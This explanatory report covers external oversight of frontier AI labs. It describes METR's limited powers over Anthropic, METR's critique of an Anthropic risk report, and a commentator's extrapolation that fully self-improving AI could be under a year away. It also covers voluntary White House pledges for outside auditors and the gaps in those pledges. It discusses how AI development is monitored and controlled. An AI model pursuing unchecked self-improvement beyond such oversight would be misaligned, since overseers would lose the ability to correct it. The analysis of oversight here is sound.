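METR has no veto over what Anthropic builds, and Gyges notes that the company could withdraw METR's access. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and, under terms announced in October, can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded. The finding put pressure on Anthropic to make a better case, but the company did not have to delay anything until it did. After the November assessment, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential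 RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. He added that the companies could choose to stop or that others could stop them, but METR has no power to make them stop.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company also aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

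Each company picks its own auditor, and these deadlines don't specify what the auditor must be allowed to see. The pledges are voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding". An auditor who finds a serious fault will have to persuade the company, or perhaps its board committee, to act on it. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on time and release its next model before the audit is done.
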